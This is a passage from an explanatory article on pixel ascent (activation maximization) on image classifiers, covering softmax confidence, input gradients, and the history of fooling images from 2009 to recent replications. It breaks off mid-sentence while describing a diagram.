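# Images made from noise or a blank start by gradient ascent on an image classifier

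## What a classifier computes and what its gradient says about the pixels

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as dog breeds, handwritten digits or diseases of apple leaves. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. Anyone who has a copy of the network can also use it to make images. They start from a blank or random image, calculate how each pixel would have to change for the network to rate the image more highly as (say) a goldfish, make a small change of that kind, and repeat. Researchers have done this since 2009, mostly under the name activation maximization, though a plainer name is pixel ascent. The network often classifies the result with near-certainty, but people often cannot tell what it is supposed to show.

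### From pixels to confidence

A digital color image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. *Lecture 8* of a University of Washington course (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026) uses a typical input size of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network receives only this list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. If every number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits, and almost all of those images look like television static.

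The output is a much shorter list, with one number per category. ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images in its most widely used version, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). A network for ImageNet therefore turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000 through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants, called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative ones with zero. Such a network has millions of weights.

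Each of the 1,000 outputs is a class score (the literature also says "logit"). A class score can be negative, and it has no natural upper limit, so on its own it is not a probability. A formula called softmax makes the conversion. Write S_c for the score of class c and p_c for its probability:

```
p_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + ... + exp(S_1000))
```

The exponential in softmax makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. With three classes and scores of 5, 2 and 1, the results are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probability of a class is the classifier's confidence in that class.

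The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores. Subtracting 100 from all three scores in the example leaves the percentages unchanged, so a confidence of 93.6% doesn't show whether the scores were high or low overall. The exponential also turns modest gaps into near-certainty. If 999 of 1,000 classes tie, the remaining class needs a lead of about 11.5 to reach 99% confidence and about 16.1 to reach 99.99%.

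### Training, and the same calculation for the pixels

Training starts from random weights and a set of labeled pictures. For each picture, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the classifier gives the correct class. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to a class's score is p − 1 for the correct class and, for every other class, the probability given to that class. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a banana 30% for banana and 20% for slug. The derivatives are then −0.7 and +0.2, so reducing the loss means raising the banana score and, less strongly, lowering the slug score.

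Nobody can set the scores directly, though, because they depend on the weights. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to compute the rate at which the chosen output changes with each weight. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a 2015 essay by Andrej Karpathy, gives the example of a weight with a gradient of −3.0 on the banana score, where increasing the weight by 0.0001 lowers the score by about 0.0003. Training adjusts all the weights slightly at once to make "banana" more likely, perhaps raising its probability from 30% to 34% on this picture, and then moves on to other pictures.

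The calculation for pixels is already sitting inside this procedure. Take a layer that multiplies inputs X by weights W to produce Y, and let G be the gradient that has arrived at Y from above. An exercise in lecture slides from Stanford University is to find the gradient for both W and X, and the answers are a pair of matrix products:

```
gradient for W = Xᵀ G
gradient for X = G Wᵀ
```

Backpropagation needs the gradient for each layer's input X, since that input is the output of the layer before it. At the first layer, X is the image. Ordinary training doesn't use the gradient there, but computing it takes very little extra computation. The result is the input gradient, a list of 150,528 numbers that give the rate at which the chosen class score (or probability) changes as each pixel value changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the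 method as related to training, except that it changes the image instead of the weights, which stay at their trained values.

The simplest case is a classifier with a single layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, S = w·x + b. The input gradient is then w itself, whatever the image. Karpathy works through an example with ten inputs:

```
x = [ 2, -1,  3, -2,  2,  2,  1, -4,  5,  1]
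w = [-1, -1,  1, -1,  1, -1,  1,  1, -1,  1]
```

With b = 0, the score is −3. This toy classifier has only two classes, so the two-class counterpart of softmax converts the score to a probability of about 5%. If every input moves by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign, each of the ten moves adds 0.5 to the score. The score rises from −3 to 2, and the probability rises to 88%. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size, a shift of about 0.00003 per input would also raise the score by 5.

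Simonyan and colleagues note that, near a given image, a deep network's class score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the gradient at that image as the weights. The gradient differs from image to image because the network is not itself a weighted sum. The approximation may fail over a large step, so pixel ascent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

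It also matters whether one asks about the score or the confidence. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

```
gradient of log p_c = gradient of S_c − Σ_k p_k × (gradient of S_k)
```

where the sum runs over all classes k. Ascent on the confidence therefore has two ways to succeed, making the image score higher for goldfish or making it score lower for the goldfish's current rivals. In neither version does the gradient contain a term for whether the altered image still looks like a photograph. It is a list of exchange rates between pixel values and one output.

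### What a probability over labels leaves out

Statisticians would call an ordinary classifier a discriminative model. It represents p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model represents how the images themselves are distributed: p(x), the probability of coming across image x at all, or p(x|y), the probability of x among images of class y. The joint probability p(x,y) covers both the image and its label, and the others all follow from it. Bayes' rule ties them together:

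```
p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)
```

Dividing by p(x) removes the information that would show an image is strange. Suppose there are two equally common classes, goldfish and tractor, and a patch of static has probability 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ among goldfish pictures and 10⁻⁹⁰⁵ among tractor pictures. Bayes' rule gives goldfish a probability of 99.999%, even though the static is absurd as a picture of either. A classifier could therefore compute p(y|x) exactly for every image and still be almost certain that static is a goldfish.

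The leading hypothesis in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) is that classifiers give unrecognizable images high confidence because they model p(y|x) rather than p(x,y). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested that with a model of p(x,y), one could see that p(x) is low for such an image and trust its label less. They could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

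Real classifiers do not have p(y|x) exactly right everywhere. The cross-entropy loss covers only the training images. Karpathy notes that one might hope for evenly spread probabilities away from the training data, but the ordinary objective does not enforce them. Softmax also makes the probabilities of the listed classes sum to 1, even for an image that belongs to none of them. Oursland calls this a closed-world assumption: there is no "none of the above", and the confidence in the top class can be arbitrarily high.

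A classifier's confidence can fail to distinguish the kind of images it was trained on from ordinary photographs of something else. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and "healthy". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the five classes, was 93.4%. Shah then gave it photographs of cars, for which its confidence should have been lower than for leaves. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen leaf gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen car. It was 0.482, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. For flowers it was 0.415.

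Shah also trained a version with five independent yes-or-no outputs, which can all be low at once. It did a good deal better, scoring 0.751 for cars, but still got one comparison in four the wrong way round. In another test, Shah kept the original network and replaced the softmax confidence with a quantity that preserves the overall level of the class scores. That barely helped (0.516). The raw scores in this network therefore did little to separate cars from leaves, and the way softmax forces classes to share probability can be only part of the explanation. These results come from one small network and one dataset.

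Calling a softmax probability "confidence" can be misleading. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about this from a decade of papers. One warning is that softmax reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, as when a blurred animal could be a wolf or a husky. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar kind of image has a different source, and a softmax probability can be close to one even when the image is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

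### Altered photographs and images from a blank start

There are two different ways to fool a classifier using its input gradient. One is to start with a real photograph that the network classifies correctly and change it very slightly. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the result, an adversarial example, as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change and makes the network give the wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in 2013. Nguyen and colleagues mention a case in which a network labels an image of a lion as a library after a change that no person can see.

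The other way starts from noise or a blank image instead of a photograph. Pixel ascent from that start can produce what Nguyen and colleagues named a fooling image, one that a network assigns to a class with high confidence although people do not recognize the class in it. Usage of the term varies. Karpathy also applies "fooling image" to altered photographs, and Farhadi and Pratt put "Fooling Images / Adversarial Examples" on a single slide. The two procedures are nearly the same but differ in their starting point.

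The starting point changes what counts as an error, however. An altered photograph of a lion still shows a lion, so any other label is wrong. Static belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, so "goldfish" is no worse a label for it than "tractor", and the network's confidence is what needs explaining. The two kinds of image also differ in their distance from real photographs. An adversarial example lies very close to one in image space, while Nguyen and colleagues place the images from a random or blank start far from the training images and deep inside the region that the network assigns to the class. They describe such images as having "blurry, discriminative features" of the class without looking like training pictures.

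That confidence can reach 99.99%. Researchers have interpreted the images in nearly opposite ways. Simonyan and colleagues said theirs visualized the network's "notion of the class". *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cautions that the huge space of possible images may contain some that strongly activate parts of a network without resembling anything natural.

The disagreement matters in practice because people still make these images to inspect networks. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran pixel ascent from random starts on a network that recognizes nine types of tissue in bowel-cancer slides. They asked four pathologists to name the tissue in the generated images and in real scans. The pathologists' agreement with one another was 0.75 for the real scans and 0.31 for the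 generated images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) proposes judging a classifier by what happens when gradient ascent starts from noise. Either the confidence should stay low, or the noise should turn into something that resembles a real example. Ordinary classifiers often become confident in images that don't resemble real examples. Experiments since 2009 bear on whether these images still show how a network represents the look of a class, or only come from a part of the input space that training left unconstrained.

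## 2009 to 2013: gradient ascent as a way to see what a network has learned

Pixel ascent began as a way to picture what a single unit in a network responds to. A unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and a hidden unit is one in a layer between the image and the output. This is easy for the first layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels. A unit's weights, laid out as an image, show the pattern that activates it most, often a pen stroke or an edge. Deeper units get their inputs from other units, so their weights don't correspond to pixels.

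The idea of working back from a network's output to its input predates 2009. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit the first algorithm to Williams and say that Linden and Kindermann rediscovered it independently. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, recommended it for examining networks. The user picks a target output, and gradient descent changes the input until the network's output is close to the target. In general, infinitely many inputs give the same output, and the starting point mainly determines which one the method finds. The networks were tiny by later standards. One example in Lu and colleagues' paper had six inputs and one output.

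### Hidden units, 2009 to 2011

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, dropped the target output and searched for the input that most activates a chosen unit, a method they named activation maximization. An alternative is to find the training images that activate the unit most, but they pointed out that this leaves open how many images to keep, what they have in common and which part of each matters.

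The search needs a limit on the pixel values. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum, so multiplying a good pattern by ten multiplies its activation by about ten, and there is no maximum to find. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the image's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the image to the average length of the training images, until the activation barely rose.

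The researchers tried gradient ascent on two kinds of network that learn from images without labels. They trained the networks on 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 100,000 patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12 pixels. Some second- and third-layer units trained on the patches detected corners, and some third-layer units trained on the digits gave patterns that the paper calls pseudo-digits. Nine different random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, which surprised the researchers because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single peak. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. Both results suggest that the pattern depends on the unit rather than on the starting noise.

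With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, though, different starting points no longer led to the same pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked on digits and smaller patches because they are simple. They hoped that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, might cope with larger patches. An ImageNet classifier's input has 376 times as many numbers as a 20 by 20 patch.

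The patterns were not typical digits or patches either. One of the two networks was also a generative model, so Erhan and colleagues could switch a unit on and draw sample images from it. The samples looked much more like the training data, while the maximized images looked more like parts of images. Restricting pixel values to the range found in real digits made the maximized images worse.

Two years later, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) applied the method to a much larger network in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained the network, which had a billion weights, on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, again without labels. To find the neuron that best detected faces, they needed a separate set of labeled test images. That neuron separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no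 face". They searched for the image of fixed norm that activates this neuron most, and took the result as confirmation that the neuron had learned the concept of a face.

### The algorithm for a class

A classifier trained with labels removes that difficulty, because each class has its own output. Simonyan and colleagues used this in 2013 on a convolutional network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On test photographs its first guess was wrong 39.7% of the time, slightly better than a comparable network of the period. For a class c they looked for an image I that maximizes

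```
S_c(I) − λ ||I||²
```

The first term is the class score. The second, known as L2 regularization, is a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values, and the constant λ sets how many points of score a given amount of pixel change has to earn. Because of the square, doubling a pixel's value quadruples its cost, so the penalty favors small changes to many pixels over large changes to a few. (It also has a reading as a Gaussian image prior, an assumption that pixel values cluster around an average.)

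Written out, with x for the image, the procedure is short:

```
x ← starting image
repeat
    compute S_c(x)                     (forward pass)
    g ← input gradient of S_c at x     (backward pass)
    x ← (1 − γ) x + η g                (decay, then step)
until the stopping rule applies
display x + the average training image
```

Here η is the step size. The decay factor comes from the penalty. The gradient of −λ||x||² is −2λx, so a step of size η along it shrinks the image by the fraction γ = 2ηλ. Decay subtracts the most from the largest values. With γ = 0.01, a pixel at 100 loses 1 per step and a pixel at 1 loses 0.01. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that this tends to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture, and they combined it with stronger constraints such as blurring.

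Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. Before training, they had subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so an input of zeros represented the average photograph. They added the average back at the end. Nguyen and colleagues in 2014 also started from the average but added faint noise, with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range. The noise breaks the symmetry of the blank start, and different draws lead to different final images.

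Stopping rules also vary. Erhan and colleagues waited for the activation to level off, and Nguyen and colleagues, in their runs without decay, stopped when confidence reached 99.99%. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, take a fixed 1,000 steps. They apply the method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design without convolutional layers. Their loop adjusts the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, applies a random change such as a shift, rotation or rescaling before each step, and has no decay.

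### Four pixels and two classes

An example small enough to do by hand shows what the loop produces. Take an image of four pixels and a classifier with two classes, whose scores are weighted sums with these weights:

```
w1 = ( 2, −1, 0.5, 0)
w2 = (−1,  2, 0.5, 0)
```

The first pixel counts for class 1 and against class 2, and the second does the reverse. The third counts equally for both, as green grass might in a classifier that tells cows from horses. The fourth has no effect on either score.

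With λ = 0.5, the gradient of the penalty term is −x. The gradient of the class 1 score is always w1, so the two cancel when x = w1. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces x with 0.9x + 0.1w1. If the image starts as all zeros, the first step turns it into a faint copy of w1 and raises the confidence in class 1 from 50% to 71%. After ten steps, the confidence is 99.7%. At the optimum, the scores are 5.25 for class 1 and −3.75 for class 2, and the confidence is 99.988%.

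Without the penalty, the class 1 score would keep rising by 0.525 at every step. The penalty also removes noise from the starting image. The gradient for the fourth pixel is zero, so any noise there would remain if the penalty didn't shrink it by a tenth at each step.

### Class score or confidence

Ascent on the confidence gives a different picture. With two classes, the gradient of log p₁ simplifies to

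```
p₂ × (w1 − w2) = p₂ × (3, −3, 0, 0)
```

The third pixel is part of the classifier's pattern for class 1, but class 2 shares it, so changing it doesn't affect the confidence. Ascent from a blank image therefore leaves that pixel at zero and produces (a, −a, 0, 0), where a keeps growing. When this image has the same length as w1, a is about 1.62, the class 1 score is 4.86 and the confidence is 99.994%. The confidence is higher than for the earlier image, but the class 1 score is lower.

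Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class score rather than the softmax probability, essentially because the probability of one class can go up when the scores of other classes go down. They also tried maximizing the probability and reported only that the results were "not visually prominent", which they took to confirm their reasoning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from class scores. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, likewise advise using class scores, explaining that maximizing a softmax output favors features unique to its class, possibly at the expense of features that other classes share.

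Olah and colleagues were less sure of the reason. They suggested that the softmax may make optimization harder. This is plausible, because the gradient of the probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when a class starts at one chance in a thousand. But they also tried a mathematically equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimize, and it seemed no better than the raw probability. That result counts somewhat against the explanation, although they give no measurements. They add that the probability can work as an objective when combined with a strong enough learned image prior.

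There is also a reason to maximize the softmax output. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that raising one class score can raise the score of a similar class even more. In their example, an image that maximizes the score for hartebeest is likely to strongly excite the output for impala, another antelope. The same thing happens in the four-pixel classifier if it gains a third class with weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0). The best image for class 1 is still w1, but it now scores 7.25 for the third class and 5.25 for class 1, and confidence in class 1 falls to about 12%. Maximizing the softmax output or its logarithm is therefore the better choice for finding what sets hartebeest apart from every other class.

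The two objectives suit different questions, and researchers still use the class score for the question Simonyan and colleagues asked. Zhu and Cangelosi, for example, choose it and argue that a high probability doesn't imply a high score.

### The optimum is a copy of its own gradient

In the four-pixel example the finished image was equal to the weights. Something similar holds for any network. At a maximum of S_c(x) − λ||x||² the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so if x* is the finished image,

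```
gradient of S_c at x*  =  2λ x*
```

The image equals the input gradient at that image, divided by 2λ. Jiang and colleagues derived this in 2018, using a penalty with a factor of one half, which removes the 2. They remarked that nobody seemed to have noted it before, although the penalty had been used often for years. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, the gradient is the same at every input, so the image is the unit's weights divided by 2λ.

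Fixing the length of the image, as Erhan and colleagues and Le and colleagues did, gives the same result. Images of a given length form the surface of a sphere. If the gradient had any component along this surface, a small move in that direction would raise the activation. At the maximum, the gradient must therefore point straight out from the center, in the same direction as the image.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so ascent has to find an image that matches the gradient computed at that image. Before the average photograph is added back, a pixel in the result is positive if brightening it would raise the score, negative if darkening it would, and zero if changing it would make no difference. If the gradient at that image is noisy, the finished image is just as noisy. This match holds only if the run reaches a maximum with this penalty alone, so stopping early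 or blurring the image along the way breaks it.

Simonyan and colleagues also computed this gradient at photographs. Its size at each pixel gives a saliency map, which shows where the class score is most sensitive to changes in the image. They used these maps to estimate where objects were and entered the estimates in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though they had trained the network only on labels, without object positions. The gradient at a photograph therefore contains information about the object. This gives some reason to take the class images seriously, but ascent from a blank start ends far from any photograph, and the contest didn't test the gradient there.

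### What the 2013 images showed

Simonyan and colleagues called their results understandable and pointed out that a single image captures several aspects of how a class looks. Nguyen and colleagues mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in the same pictures, with features such as the ears repeated across an image. Yosinski and colleagues called the pictures only "slightly discernible".

The repetition is not surprising, because neither term in the objective restricts a fox to one head. Gradient ascent will tend to add a second pair of ears elsewhere in the picture if doing so raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. The images are thus decent evidence that the network uses ears to recognize foxes, but weak evidence about whether it also uses their position on the head.

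The paper shows images for only some of the 1,000 classes. It doesn't test whether people can name the classes or report how confident the network was in the images. Readers can't work out the confidence from the objective, because a high score for one class may come with a higher score for another, as with the hartebeest and the impala. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this omission in 2014 and repeated the procedure with some changes, raising the confidence directly.

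## 2014 and 2015: unrecognizable images classified with 99.99% confidence

Nguyen and colleagues posted *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* in December 2014 and published it at a computer vision conference in 2015. They repeated the procedure of Simonyan and colleagues using a publicly available, pretrained version of AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier. Its first guess was wrong on 42.6% of test photographs. More accurate networks existed by then, but Nguyen and colleagues doubted that a better one would change the results.

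### Pixel ascent up to 99.99%

Each run started from the average ImageNet photograph plus faint Gaussian noise and followed the gradient of the target class's softmax probability until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. With no other constraint, this happened quickly. The runs stopped at 99.99%, so the figure doesn't show how high the confidence could have gone. The paper shows the results for 20 classes and describes them as mostly unrecognizable, which is the researchers' own judgment, since they didn't ask other people to name the pictures. In a 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which they start from a fully random image and raise the score for "bell pepper". A near-copy of AlexNet classifies the resulting image as a bell pepper, but it is a fine-grained pattern that doesn't look like anything in particular.

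*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) describes three variants that make the images easier to recognize. The first multiplies the image by 0.99 at every step, after subtracting the average photograph. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty produces the same decay, with γ = 0.01. Average confidence fell slightly, to 98.591%.

The second variant uses a weaker decay (γ = 0.001) and adds two operations after each step. A slight Gaussian blur, with a radius of 0.3 pixels, removes some of the finest detail. Setting the weakest 20% of pixels to zero keeps small changes scattered over the image from accumulating.

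The third variant blurs somewhat more and takes smaller steps along the gradient. Decay and blur apply at full strength at every step, whatever the step size, so smaller gradient steps increase their relative effect. Many classes never reached 99% confidence with this variant, though some of the pictures were clearer.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the lower confidence by pointing out that the objective now contains something besides confidence. The gradient of the softmax probability shows how this works:

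```
gradient of p_c = p_c × (1 − p_c) × (gradient of S_c − R)
```

Here R is the average gradient of the other class scores, weighted by their probabilities. The factor p_c × (1 − p_c) is 0.25 when the confidence is 50%, about 0.014 at 98.6% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. The gradient step therefore shrinks as confidence approaches 100%, while decay keeps removing 1% of the image at every step, until the two cancel. The difference in brackets would have to be about 140 times larger to keep an image of the same size at 99.99% instead of 98.6%.

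The four-pixel classifier from the previous section behaves the same way. Ascent on the probability of class 1 turned a blank image into (a, −a, 0, 0). Without decay, the confidence passes 99.99% when a is about 1.54. With decay γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, a settles at about 0.64 and the confidence at 97.8%.

Any additional constraint lowers AlexNet's confidence somewhat, so these runs don't show that clearer pictures receive lower confidence because of their clarity. The drop can also be small, since an image can show dog faces or fox ears and still receive more than 98% confidence.

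The supplement also shows several images for each class, made from different draws of the starting noise. Each is a different local optimum, an image that no small change would improve. According to the 2019 survey, though, different starts often lead to similar results. Both can be true because several local optima can contain much the same features in different arrangements. Since the optima do differ, a single image is a poor guide to everything AlexNet would classify as a goldfish.

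### Two searches that don't use the gradient

Most of the paper is about images that Nguyen and colleagues made with an evolutionary algorithm instead of the input gradient. The algorithm changes images at random and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence. It needs only the network's output probabilities, whereas pixel ascent needs its weights.

The algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. In each round it picks one of these images at random, alters it and runs the result through the network. If the altered image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. An image kept for one class can therefore become the starting point for another class's image.

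The two searches differ in how they store an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own three numbers, for hue, saturation and brightness. A 256 by 256 image therefore has 196,608 numbers, all random at first, and mutation changes each one independently. The other search stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that computes each pixel's color from its coordinates using functions such as sines and Gaussians. A sine produces repetition and a Gaussian produces symmetry, so one mutation can alter the whole picture in an orderly way.

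When Nguyen and colleagues used AlexNet's confidence to select which CPPN images to breed, the search produced abstract patterns with confidences of 99.99% and more. They had hoped for recognizable images, and had some reason to expect them. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose which pictures will have offspring, people had already bred CPPN images that looked like familiar objects, and AlexNet often gave those images labels related to the ones their breeders had chosen.

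The direct encoding did much worse, with a median confidence of 21.59% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. Images for 45 classes reached 99% or more, and these images looked like static. The CPPN search reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. That run took about four days on 128 processor cores, according to *Fooling Code* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune), the software released with the paper.

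Both searches succeeded much more easily on handwritten digits. In under 50 generations, they produced static-like images for all ten digits that a small network classified with 99.99% confidence, though it misread fewer than 1% of real digits. Nguyen and colleagues first suspected that the cause was the dataset's small size, only 60,000 images, so they moved on to ImageNet. The direct encoding did poorly there, which seemed to support the idea, but the CPPN search and pixel ascent then succeeded on the same network.

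For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues measured AlexNet's confidence on real photographs, using all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which the network had not trained on.

| Images given to AlexNet | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All validation photographs | median 60.3% |
| Photographs it classified correctly | median 86.7% |
| Photographs it classified wrongly | median 33.7% |
| Pixel ascent without decay | 99.99%, where the runs stopped |
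| Pixel ascent with 1% decay per step | average 98.591% |
| Evolved images, direct encoding | median 21.59% |
| Evolved images, CPPN encoding | median 88.11% |

Confidence carries information about photographs, as the gap between 86.7% and 33.7% shows, but it doesn't help filter out images made to maximize it. A rule that rejected everything below 99.99% would still accept the images from unconstrained pixel ascent, and it would reject more than half of the photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly.

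The direct encoding's median confidence of 21.59% mostly reflects how long the search ran, rather than how well AlexNet resists static. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both searches with the original settings and got similar medians, 25.89% for the direct encoding and 90.81% for CPPNs. When they increased the direct encoding's search from 8,000 to 50,000 tries per class, its median rose to 99.91%.

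Gupta and colleagues also tested two later networks. ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, was harder to fool, with a median confidence of 79.51% for the direct encoding and the larger budget. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, was easier to fool, reaching 95.08% on the original budget and 99.49% on the larger one. The prediction that small improvements in accuracy would make little difference has held up well, even for a design that did not exist in 2014.

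Their own method, SPOOF, is simpler than either search and close to pixel ascent by trial and error. It starts from a black image and repeatedly sets one color value of a randomly chosen pixel to a random number, keeping the change if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, with between 1.25% and 3.62% of the pixels changed. To a person, the images look black with scattered colored dots.

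Even with CPPNs, confidence in the 2014 search stayed low for ImageNet's dog and cat classes, which number well over a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that AlexNet trained on many more pictures of dogs and cats than of, say, cars, so it may have learned those classes better. The other is that the classes are so closely related that an image with something dog-like in it raises the scores for dozens of breeds, and softmax then divides the probability among them.

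Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) had the same difficulty in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* They tried to fool ResNet-50 with single-color images in which only five pixels differ, and failed for almost all ImageNet classes. Dogs and cats were especially hard. They suspect this is because breeds compete, since a change that raises the score for golden retriever almost always raises the score for collie too. Neither experiment separates this effect from that of more training pictures. Competition should matter less when gradient ascent on the pixels maximizes the confidence, because this also tends to lower the scores of competing classes.

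### Do other networks accept the same images?

AlexNet might classify an image with 99.99% confidence because of an accident in its weights. In that case, a second network trained from different random initial weights should give the image an unrelated label. If the image instead contains features that networks generally learn from ImageNet, the second network should give it the same label.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with CPPN images but not with images from pixel ascent, so the results apply to the latter only by analogy. They trained two networks with the same architecture and data but different starting weights, evolved 1,000 images for each, and gave each set to the other network. On average, the two networks agreed on the most likely class for 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Both had at least 99% confidence in the same class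 for only 6.1%. When they agreed on the label, the network an image was evolved for was the more confident one in 96.6% of cases.

Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a more accurate network from 2014, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Both rates are still around 200 times that of random guessing.

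So the label depends considerably on features that different networks learn from the same photographs, while the very high confidence seems specific to one network's weights. The pattern was different for digits. The networks agreed on 46.0% of the images, and both were at least 99% confident on 27.3%. Images evolved to be a 9, a 6 or a 2 transferred best between networks, and separate runs repeatedly produced similar designs for these digits.

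A search can find images that fool several networks at once, even though an image made to fool one network may not fool another. The supplement describes a search against an ensemble of three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, with the average of their probabilities as the confidence. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence over all 1,000 classes was 65.2%, and 231 classes had images with a confidence of at least 90%. For the average to be that high, each network must have given the image a probability of at least 70%. CaffeNet has nearly the same design as AlexNet, though, so the ensemble was less varied than three distinct designs would be. This search, too, used evolution instead of pixel ascent.

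Simonyan and colleagues' pictures repeat features, with fox ears all over the image. Many of the evolved CPPN images also repeat a motif, but CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so the pattern alone doesn't show that repetition raises AlexNet's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by removing some of the copies by hand. Confidence fell slightly in many images, so extra copies do raise it, but most of the effect comes from having the motif at all.

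They concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features of objects more than their overall structure. A network that had learned how a remote control is put together should become less confident when an image contains far more buttons than a real remote would. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a modest number of hand-edited images. A network may also have learned something about overall structure but give it too little weight to offset a large number of buttons.

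### Why strange images fall inside a class

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a discriminative model can learn to classify photographs correctly using only the features that distinguish the classes, so an image made to maximize its confidence needs only those features too. Their evolved starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball image has red stitching on white, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. People usually couldn't name these images unprompted, but once they know the label, they can often see which features match it.

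The paper also describes this geometrically. A classifier assigns every possible image to a class, dividing the space of images into regions separated by decision boundaries, where the most probable class changes. Photographs of a class occupy only a small part of its region, and training doesn't require the other images in that region to look like them.

A rough calculation shows how small that part can be. AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three color channels, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose, much too generously, that photographs of goldfish filled a box covering half the range of each number. The box would take up one part in 2^154,587 of the space, a fraction with more than 46,000 zeros after the decimal point. If the 1,000 classes divided the space equally, the region classified as goldfish would take up one part in 1,000.

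The size of the class regions alone would explain why AlexNet assigns static to a class, but not why it does so with high confidence, since confidence could still be low everywhere away from the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues add a second assumption, that confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary. A synthetic image deep inside the goldfish region would then get high confidence even if it is far from any photograph of a goldfish. In support, they cite work from the same month that attributes large regions of high confidence to the nearly linear behavior of such networks in high-dimensional spaces.

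A diagram in the paper shows this in two dimensions. The training images of a class sit close together near the boundary with another class, and the class's region stretches far beyond them. The diagram contains three kinds of synthetic image:

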